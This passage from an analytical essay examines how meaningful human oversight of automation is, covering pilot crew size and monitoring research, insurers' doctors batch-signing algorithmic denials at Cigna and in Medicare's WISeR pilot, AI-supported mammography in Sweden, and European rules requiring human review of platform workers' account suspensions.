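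The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, resisted the move to smaller crews. In 1970 arbitrators kept a third crew member on United's Boeing 737s, which regulators had approved for a crew of two. Pilots at Wien, another airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its 737 crews to two, and accepted the smaller crew two years later. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the new DC-9-80 for two pilots in 1980, ALPA objected again. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force made up of a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general.

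The task force held ten days of hearings and reported in July 1981. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) records that ALPA argued a third person added a margin of safety by watching for other aircraft, sharing work at busy moments, shielding the pilots from distractions and covering for a pilot who fell ill. ALPA did not generally claim that two-person crews were unsafe. Manufacturers and airlines replied that reliable automation had left the third person with too little to do, and that a bored crew member distracted the pilots.

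To test these claims, the task force compiled 230 accidents involving US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
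| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Three-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per hour, but the task force considered the rate per departure more meaningful because most accidents happen near airports.

McLucas and colleagues concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews, which is somewhat stronger than the accident figures support. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true crew-related accident rate for two-person crews could be anywhere from about half to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. The comparison is also imperfect because two-person crews flew smaller jets on shorter routes.

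Some evidence favoured the union. Two-person crews reported significantly more departures from their assigned altitude. When three-person crews reported near misses in which they had seen the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third person had spotted it first in 37 percent of cases. But these reports were voluntary. In 12 separate approach and landing accidents, the third person had warned the pilot of a deviation in only 2. The task force rejected a United Airlines study in which the third crew member saw more traffic, because every participant had an interest in the result.

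ALPA wanted the FAA to test each new design with crews of two and three. McLucas and colleagues answered that differences in training, experience and procedures would hide any effect of crew size, which was probably true of any trial small enough to be practical. They found no safety reason to add a third person to the DC-9-80 or to the upcoming Boeing 757 and 767. Flight engineers gradually disappeared as airlines retired older aircraft. As with railway firemen, the extra person had done real work, but nobody could show that this work prevented accidents.

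The finding does not imply that one pilot would be enough. The task force counted 59 cases from 1971 to 1980 in which a crew member became incapacitated in flight, but found no fatal accident linked to known incapacitation on US scheduled airlines. In a two-person crew, that record depended on the other pilot.

### How well pilots monitor

Two experiments at NASA's Ames Research Center show what airline pilots think about when automation handles much of the flying. In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 Boeing 747 pilots fly an arrival into New York in a simulator. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something broader about the flight such as planning ahead, or something unrelated.

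With more automation, thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50 to 27 percent of answers, and broader thoughts about the flight rose from 29 to 56 percent, as advocates of cockpit automation had promised. Pilots' minds did not wander more with more automation, but they did when the arrival was going to plan. Unrelated thoughts then made up 21 percent of answers, compared with 7 percent when it was not. They reached 25 percent when nobody was operating the automation's controls. Pilots who knew that researchers were evaluating them may well have under-reported such thoughts, and minds may wander more during a long cruise, which is duller than an arrival into New York.

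In the 2015 experiment, sixteen 747 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 hours of flying, acted as pilot monitoring and had to call out altitudes during descents. They missed 35 of 142 callouts (25 percent), and only one pilot missed none. Pilots did not miss more callouts as each period of about 16 minutes went on, perhaps because radio calls and other tasks kept interrupting their monitoring. But those tasks also caused misses. Pilots made 82 percent of callouts when they were free to monitor and 42 percent when they were talking or operating equipment.

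In 36 percent of their answers, pilots said they were thinking about something unrelated. When the flight offered natural breaks between altitudes, their minds tended to wander after they made a callout, which did little harm. When the altitudes came one right after another, their minds still wandered, and they missed callouts.

A missed callout is much less serious than a missed failure, because the autopilot usually levels the aircraft off anyway. The experimenters had also told the other pilot not to volunteer help. If two real pilots each missed a quarter of these events independently, they would both miss the same event only about 6 percent of the time. But the same radio call or puzzling display can distract both pilots, and both can misunderstand the automation in the same way.

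In the same research programme, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested pilots' skill at flying without automation for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They found that pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Those whose minds wandered more while using automation tended to have more trouble with these tasks.

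### A misunderstanding at San Francisco

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor captain sat beside him. At about 1,600 feet the pilot flying selected an automatic mode that made the aircraft start climbing toward a previously set altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

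The autothrottle normally adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed. Pulling back the levers in that mode made it stop doing so and leave the levers where they were. The pilot flying believed it would still keep the aircraft from slowing too much. Neither captain noticed the mode change, although their displays showed it.

The aircraft slowed to its correct approach speed of 137 knots at about 500 feet, some 35 seconds before impact, and kept slowing. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it no longer could. It struck the seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people aboard died. Three of the flight's four pilots were in the cockpit.

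The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. It also named the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not adequately explained. The pilots had authority, working controls, about half a minute to act and the information in front of them, but they did not attend to that information or understand what the autothrottle was doing. A second pilot is least useful when both pilots rely on the same automatic system to monitor the speed.

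### A recovery over Western Australia

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. The flight-control computers reacted as if the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down, throwing people against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, and after a delay the aircraft responded. He stopped the descent after 650 feet. Less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

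The pilots could not tell whether the plane would dive a third time. They diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield on the coast, where the captain landed by hand about 50 minutes after the first dive. The dives injured 119 of the 315 people aboard, but nobody died.

The false commands were brief, so the computers might have stopped pushing the nose down whatever the captain did. But the autopilot was off, and somebody had to recover the lost height, judge which warnings to believe and reach a runway. The pilots had time to do this because the aircraft was high.

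The first officer had left for a rest break minutes before the trouble began, and a relief pilot had taken his seat. If the crew had been only two pilots and one had been asleep, the captain would have faced the first dive alone.

### The European study of one-pilot cruise

Manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider flights in which two pilots would take off and land together, but one would sleep during part of the cruise while the other flew alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls such flights extended minimum-crew operations. Single-pilot operations, a more distant prospect, would put only one pilot in the cockpit for the whole flight.

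EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to find out whether reduced crews could be as safe as two pilots. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares one-pilot cruise with two-pilot flying in scenarios including fire, bad weather, engine failure and a sick passenger. It draws on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two experiments in full simulators. The experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator covered fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep, and the one in an A350 simulator covered normal flight and system failures.

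European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes during cruise. The manufacturers' proposal would leave a pilot alone for two hours or more. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during these periods, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping pilot cannot take over immediately. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery badly. Most participants in the A350 experiment found it hard to follow a procedure that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. If the cabin lost pressure, the sleeper might have 15 seconds to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

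Rutten and colleagues also doubted that equipment could replace a second pilot in noticing illness. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No available instrument detects every kind of impairment, and a system that relies on unusual control inputs is of little use during cruise, when the pilot doesn't need to make any. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but cargo flights have no cabin crew.

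A lone pilot also has nobody to check her decisions. In the A350 experiment, one pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

Some results were more favourable. The pilot flying alone in the A320 experiment rated the workload as comfortable or lower, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. In the fire test, however, the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

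Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that cruising with one pilot is as safe as cruising with two. That does not show that it is more dangerous. The experiments were small, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the planned systems, so they could not judge how well these would work.

EASA stopped work toward new rules. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, it expects cockpits to have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups before it reconsiders. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) describes how interest had moved to future "smart cockpit"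 technology by September 2025. The American two-pilot rule was still in force in 2026.

### The manufacturers' case and the unions' case

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits already automate most of the work of cruising, and that better automation, assistance from the ground and medical monitoring could make up for the missing pilot. The benefit would come on long flights, which now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the others can rest. The history of the flight engineer partly supports their argument, because regulators once required this third crew member and better equipment made the job unnecessary.

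The saving may be smaller than it looks. Rutten and colleagues assumed that Europe would keep its present limits on pilots' flying hours, and on that basis expected no real economic benefit from a one-pilot cruise. Airlines would also have to pay for new systems and training. The proposal therefore makes commercial sense mainly if regulators also let two pilots fly longer routes than the rules now allow, which would make fatigue a greater concern.

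The unions' opposition is broader. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* argues that the push for smaller crews is only about cutting costs. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, welcomed the 2025 study as a sign that single-pilot airliners had stalled, at least for now. Pilots would lose jobs if long flights carried fewer of them. But the 1981 task force thought it equally wrong to reduce the unions' case to job security or the airlines' case to profit, and the European researchers reached the unions' main conclusion without sharing their interest in protecting jobs.

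The pilots' union ALPA estimates that when pilots step in to deal with a malfunction, no accident follows 99.9994 percent of the time, and it credits about 50 million such outcomes to crews of at least two. The figure is good evidence that aircraft with pilots are very safe. But because airliners always carry two pilots, it doesn't show how many of those malfunctions one pilot would have handled. It also doesn't show how many would have been harmless if nobody had acted.

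### What the second pilot adds

If the rule's only purpose were to ensure that someone could overrule the automation, one alert pilot would usually be enough, because she can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand alone. In an emergency, a second pilot makes this easier by working through checklists and talking to controllers while the first flies.

Cross-checking adds more, though less reliably. The wrong diversion airport is the kind of error a colleague can catch, because the pilots had time to discuss it and the other pilot looked at it afresh. The missed callouts and the San Francisco crash show how often monitoring fails when pilots are busy, distracted or relying on the same system.

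Covering for an incapacitated colleague is the simplest of these jobs, and the evidence for it is the strongest. The second pilot has to notice that the person beside her has stopped responding and then fly an aircraft she already knows how to fly, which is easier than noticing a subtle fault in a machine that almost never fails.

The task force's 59 incapacitations amount to a little over one per million departures. Airlines now have a fatal accident about once in every five to ten million flights. If airliners had a single pilot and could not land themselves, and even one in ten incapacitations destroyed the aircraft, the fatal accident rate would, by a rough calculation, double.

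A second pilot can also be a danger. In March 2015 a Germanwings first officer waited until the captain left the cockpit, then locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. The first officer had authority, time, information and attention, and used them to crash the aircraft. The rule requiring two pilots on the aircraft did not help once only one was in the cockpit. Allowing one pilot to fly alone during cruise would make such absences long and routine.

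Equipment may eventually take over part of the second pilot's job. Since 2020 some small aircraft have had a system that can choose an airport and land if the pilot cannot. An airliner that could do this dependably, even with damaged systems or in bad weather, would depend much less on a second pilot to take over if the other were incapacitated. The pilots' checks on each other may be harder to automate. Rutten and colleagues expect machines to check some predictable tasks but found nothing that could replace a second pilot's judgment on decisions such as where to land.

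## Doctors required to decide insurance denials

Unlike an airline's first officer, who may fly for years without having to overrule the automation, a doctor who reviews denials for a health insurer must decide every case. Many American states forbid insurers to reject a claim on medical grounds until one of their doctors has reviewed it. She is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and she can formally reject anything the software proposes. Her control over the outcome depends mostly on how much time she has and what information she can see.

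Insurers make these decisions mainly during prior authorization, when a doctor asks before treatment whether the insurer will cover it, and claims review, when the insurer decides after treatment whether to pay. At either point, the insurer may assess whether the treatment is medically necessary for the patient. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84 percent used AI or machine learning for tasks that included prior authorization.

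The software compares a request with the insurer's coverage rules and can approve it without human review if it fits. If it doesn't fit, a nurse traditionally screens it and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides.

### Cigna's batches

In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had shortened this process. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would cover each test or procedure. When a claim paired a test with a diagnosis not on the list, software called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director.

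Former Cigna employees said the company's medical directors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one doctor said. Cigna's internal records showed its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Someone who reads 240 words a minute reads about five words in 1.2 seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work for 75 doctors. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than 10 seconds for each claim, so she could not have read the files however conscientious she was.

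Cigna's savings depended on this speed. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, denying the test saved money only if nobody reviewed the claims properly. Cigna added it to the list. If a law had made the doctors read each file, the company would probably have paid many of these claims, because reviewing them would have cost more.

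Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anybody care. The evidence against Cigna is nonetheless strong, because the counts come from its own records and Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system and still defends it, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. The records do not show how many of the denials were wrong, and a mismatch between a test and a diagnosis may often be a good reason not to pay.

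Patients can appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 percent to do so. Even if that many had appealed and all had won, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, which nobody could have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

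According to congressional committee figures reported by ProPublica, patients in Cigna's Medicare plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80 percent of those appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials was probably lower than 80 percent. PBS reported that across a wider group of insurers, patients appealed only about 0.2 percent of 49 million denials in 2021. A reviewer who wrongly signs a denial will therefore seldom hear about it, and so lacks the feedback that helped Mackworth's observers stay accurate.

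In 2023, The Hospitalist described a California class action in which two Cigna members alleged that the company broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. KFF reported in May 2026 that suits over insurers' algorithms were still moving through the courts.

### California's SB 1120

California passed SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in 2024. The California Medical Association sponsored it, according to the association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024). The association's interest differs from that of the Teamsters or the pilots' unions because most of its roughly 50,000 members treat patients and do not review claims for insurers. They gain more from having their own requests approved than from the reviewing jobs.

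*California SB 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do that. The reviewer must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable", and the patient's individual circumstances. Software may still approve requests without human review. This concentrates doctors' time on the decisions that can deprive a patient of care, but does not protect patients from useless or harmful treatment.

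These rules give the reviewer authority and require her to use the relevant information. A doctor who signed 50 denials without opening a file would break them, even if the patients had already been treated, since the law also covers reviews after treatment. An insurer might argue that a patient's history is not "applicable" to a cheap routine test, but it would still have to consider the other two items.

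The time limits in SB 1120 are all maximums. The insurer must decide within five business days in ordinary cases, 72 hours in urgent ones and 30 days when it reviews care already given. It can meet these deadlines by hiring more doctors or by giving each doctor less time per case. For health plans, the law sets no minimum review time and no limit on caseload. A doctor who opened each file for only ten seconds would be hard to defend, but without a numerical standard to cite, a regulator would have to argue that she had not really considered each case.

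Under SB 1120, regulators may inspect the software, must check compliance during their periodic on-site surveys of health plans, and can fine a plan for each failure. However, the law does not require insurers to record how long the doctor had the file open, and a short time would be the simplest evidence that she had not read it. The Cigna figures existed because the company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

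The law also largely leaves it to the insurer to make sure the doctor reviews cases attentively. It allows the software to show its recommendation before she has formed her own view, which makes automation bias more likely. A regulator could require her to record her opinion before seeing the recommendation in a sample of cases, or could insert some plainly wrong denials into her queue and count how many she signs.

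Each denial sent to a treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so that the doctor can supply a missing fact or argue the case. The rule also identifies an individual with a decision that her employer may have given her a few seconds to make, although the plan pays any fines.

### Other states and federal law

Several other states have passed similar laws. KFF reports that Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary, Alabama requires insurers' AI to consider the patient's clinical history, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit automated systems at any time. KFF lists human review, disclosure and audits among the main themes of these laws, but not a minimum time per case.

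State laws also don't cover many of the people they seem to protect. Most workers with insurance through their employer belong to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims. A federal statute, ERISA, exempts these plans from most state insurance law and requires only a "full and fair" review. No federal guidance yet explains what that means when software is involved. The Labor Department brought a case against a large claims administrator that had allegedly denied claims in bulk without judging each one, and the settlement created a fund to compensate patients. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome, which might include some of the state laws on insurance denials.

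### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Original Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, had required prior authorization for only a few services. In January 2026 a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) extended the requirement in six states to 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors who don't request authorization in advance face a review before Medicare pays. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, assigned one technology company to each state.

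CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that a human clinician with relevant expertise will review every denial. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the clinician's task as a medical review to "confirm" that the request fails Medicare's criteria, which implies that the company has already reached its conclusion. The clinician has the medical records that the treating doctor submitted, and so can know far more than Cigna's doctors did. A treating doctor who resubmits the request can also ask to discuss it with a clinician who has specialist knowledge. The guide calls for a decision within three days, but its rules for reviewing requests do not say how long the clinician should spend.

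The company employs this clinician, and CMS pays the company a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for a service. CMS withholds the payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, and it reduces payments to companies with low scores for accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, says they show that a low score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 percent.

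Suppose a company's software proposes 1,000 denials, 200 of them wrong, and the company earns $100 per denial. If its clinicians correct all 200 errors, it earns $80,000. If they correct none, 10 denials are later reversed, and its payment is cut by the full 10 percent, it earns 990 × $100 × 0.9 = $89,100. Careful review would earn the company more only if treating doctors and patients could get more than about 110 of the 200 errors reversed without that review. Unlimited resubmissions, which the company must process at its own expense, make that more likely than Cigna's appeals did, and CMS can expel a company that is often inaccurate.

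The first results are worrying but hard to interpret. EFF found that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS chose services it thought prone to waste, so many of the denials may have been correct. But Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS itself wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". A wound-care clinician told HMP Global Learning Network that denials described information as missing when it was plainly in the patient's chart. This is only one person's account, but a reviewing clinician who had read the chart should have caught that error.

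CMS later made Virtix submit a correction plan because the company had missed 72-hour deadlines, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). Patients in pain need quick answers, and some requests had waited for weeks. But a company under pressure to answer faster may give its clinicians less time, and hasty denials are harder for an agency to detect than late answers because it must re-examine the cases. In October, EFF was still asking whether clinicians had enough time and authority to override the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026).

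The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. Hanson reports that the pilot was still running in November, under a spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

### Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial

Professionals can do much better with AI when their work is organised differently. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

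Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026. AI-supported screening found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, with no significant increase in false positives and 44 percent less reading.

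Each percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared before the next screening. The figures imply about 1.6 later cancers per 1,000 women with AI (6.4 ÷ 0.805 − 6.4) and 1.8 without it. Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. Later cancers fell by about 12 percent, which was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a real benefit is more likely, because most of them were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

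The radiologists had the image, so they could check the software's judgment against the same evidence it had used. They also had time to examine it. In a separate experiment cited in *ESR Essentials*, radiologists took about two and a half minutes per mammogram with or without AI, more than 120 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on a claim. Routine screening is probably faster, but even 30 seconds would be 25 times as long.

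The software also helped with attention. Fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer to find, and people miss more signals when signals are rare. The software flagged high-risk examinations, where cancers were more common, and gave those women a second reader. At Cigna, by contrast, the software had already made the decisions, and doctors' signatures completed them. Radiologists also have no reason to prefer one answer because it earns their employer a share of the savings, and follow-up tests can show them whether a suspicious finding was cancer.

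The trial does not show how much the radiologists contributed, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04). Much of the Swedish improvement may therefore have come from the software.

The trial also complicates the case for requiring more human review. If standard practice is two readings per examination, 44 percent less reading implies that only one radiologist read the images of about 88 percent of the women in the AI group. A law requiring two radiologists to read every mammogram would have banned the AI group's arrangement, which found more cancers.

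## Laws that give workers a human reviewer

Several laws on software that manages workers require a human reviewer with training and the authority to overrule the software, and one protects the reviewer from dismissal for using that authority. These laws go further than the union-backed truck bills, which require a person beside the machine but let the employer decide what powers that person has. Unions mostly want the review laws to protect the worker whose case is being reviewed. A driver who has lost her account gains nothing from a reviewer who is merely present, so her union has good reason to care what the reviewer can do.

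### The rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job usually qualifies. The rule has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains.

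Guidelines from Europe's data-protection authorities aim to stop companies from avoiding the rule by paying someone to approve every output. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note, explains that the guidelines require more than a symbolic human role, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The rule can therefore apply to the software even when a lender's employee formally makes the final choice.

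### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Four drivers tested the rule in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. The App Drivers and Couriers Union, which supported them, said it had seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers claimed that companies had wrongly accused them and closed their accounts.

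In Uber's account, as described in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, the two had to look beyond the software's information for facts that confirmed or ruled out fraud. Both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. In 2021 a district court accepted this explanation as proof of meaningful human intervention and dismissed the claim.

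How well the procedure protects drivers depends on whether the two employees judge each case independently. Suppose each employee spots half of the software's false accusations, and an innocent driver loses her account only when both miss the error. If they work independently, this happens 25 percent of the time. If both read the same summary and trust it equally, they tend to miss the same errors, and the figure stays close to 50 percent. A description of the procedure is not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

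The appeal court reversed the decision for three of the four drivers on 4 April 2023. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the Kraków team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on that conversation. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", so it treated the decisions as solely automated.

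Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. An interview can be symbolic too, if the interviewer has already decided, but it can also supply facts that the software lacks. For example, a driver accused of taking a detour to inflate a fare may know that the police had closed the road.

Uber lost because it could not show that its reviewers in Kraków used their power. Since Uber held the records, it was reasonable to expect the proof from Uber. The court did not find that the reviewers lacked authority. According to Uber, either of them could have saved a driver's account by disagreeing. The court also did not find that the drivers were innocent.

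The court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets allowed it to withhold all information about how the system worked. Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers, reports that the judges considered withholding everything disproportionate to the harm of an unexplained dismissal. In October 2023 a court imposed a €584,000 penalty on Uber for failing to comply, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency.

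Metikoš points out an awkward consequence of the court's decision to limit the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. If Uber had proved that its reviewers had a real influence, the drivers would have lost that right, even though a fraud score had put them under suspicion. A company that adds a competent reviewer may therefore owe the worker less information than a company without one.

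Dutch regulators later fined Uber for using no human reviewers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which followed complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has ended the practices but appealed the fine. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

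Even in Uber's version, the software blocked drivers first and employees examined the case afterwards. In Baum and Laux's terms, such a reviewer is not a gate for the suspension. She can restore the account, but the driver has already lost the income from the days it was blocked.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 regulates companies that use automated systems to organise work through an app or website. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work this way. The directive is best known for presuming that many of them are employees, but most of its rules on automated systems also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

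Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive, published on EUR-Lex, omits the word "solely" used in Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to cause the worker equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". It has no exception for contracts or consent, and it covers temporary suspensions like Uber's.

Requiring a person to approve every suspension can delay urgent ones. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver threatened her, the platform cannot legally let its software suspend him, so it needs a reviewer on duty. If the reviewer takes 20 minutes to reach the case, the driver may already have picked up another passenger. A large platform can afford night staff, but the delay is still a disadvantage when the accusation is true.

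Article 10(2) requires that the people who oversee the software have the "competence, training and authority" for the work, "including for overriding automated decisions". It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing it. Without that protection, an overseer who fears losing her job for reinstating too many drivers has no real authority. California's AB 2286 and Colorado's HB26-1286, the main truck bills, contain no similar protection.

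However, these guarantees cover the staff who oversee the system and evaluate its effects. The directive does not expressly require the "human being" who suspends an account to be one of them. Platforms must provide a contact person to discuss the decision, but that person needs only the authority to discuss it. The directive sets no qualifications for whoever answers a worker's request for review. A platform could therefore employ a well-protected oversight team and leave suspensions to junior staff with little training. A court might well reject that arrangement, as the Amsterdam court rejected Uber's. National legislatures can also forbid it, because the directive sets only minimum standards.

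The directive comes closer than most mandates to guaranteeing reviewers time, since platforms must provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight. It does not set a minimum time per case, and its deadlines are all maximums, as they are for doctors' reviews of insurance denials. The platform must give a worker written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect, and if she asks for a review, it must reply in writing within two weeks.

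A further deadline, for correcting decisions, can pass before the platform has to answer the worker's complaint. The platform must correct a decision that infringes her rights within two weeks of making it, but it has two weeks from her complaint to reply. If it suspends her on 1 March and she complains on 8 March, it must correct any infringement by 15 March but need not reply until 22 March.

Workers receive much of the information that the Amsterdam drivers had to sue for. Platforms must disclose the main factors their systems use, their relative importance and the grounds for suspending an account. The right to an explanation covers decisions that software makes or only supports, which removes the problem Metikoš identified. However, the article on explanations and review excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation, which has its own complaint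 procedures.

Workers' representatives receive fuller details, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable cost of an expert to help them. The representatives also help evaluate the system's decisions at least every two years. These evaluations could reveal errors that no individual reviewer would notice. For example, a reviewer judging one driver's suspicious detour cannot tell that the software has flagged hundreds of drivers near the same map error.

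Collective scrutiny is also the only practical kind for decisions that software makes continually. In a claim published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber violates Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides without human intervention. If a platform set a million fares a day and a person spent one minute on each, the work would take about 2,080 full-time reviewers. The directive requires a person for suspensions and dismissals but not for each fare, and relies on disclosure and periodic evaluation for most other decisions. It has no comparable rules to protect a reviewer's attention, such as a limit on how many cases she handles in a row or a ban on showing her the software's conclusion first.

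### Which countries have complied

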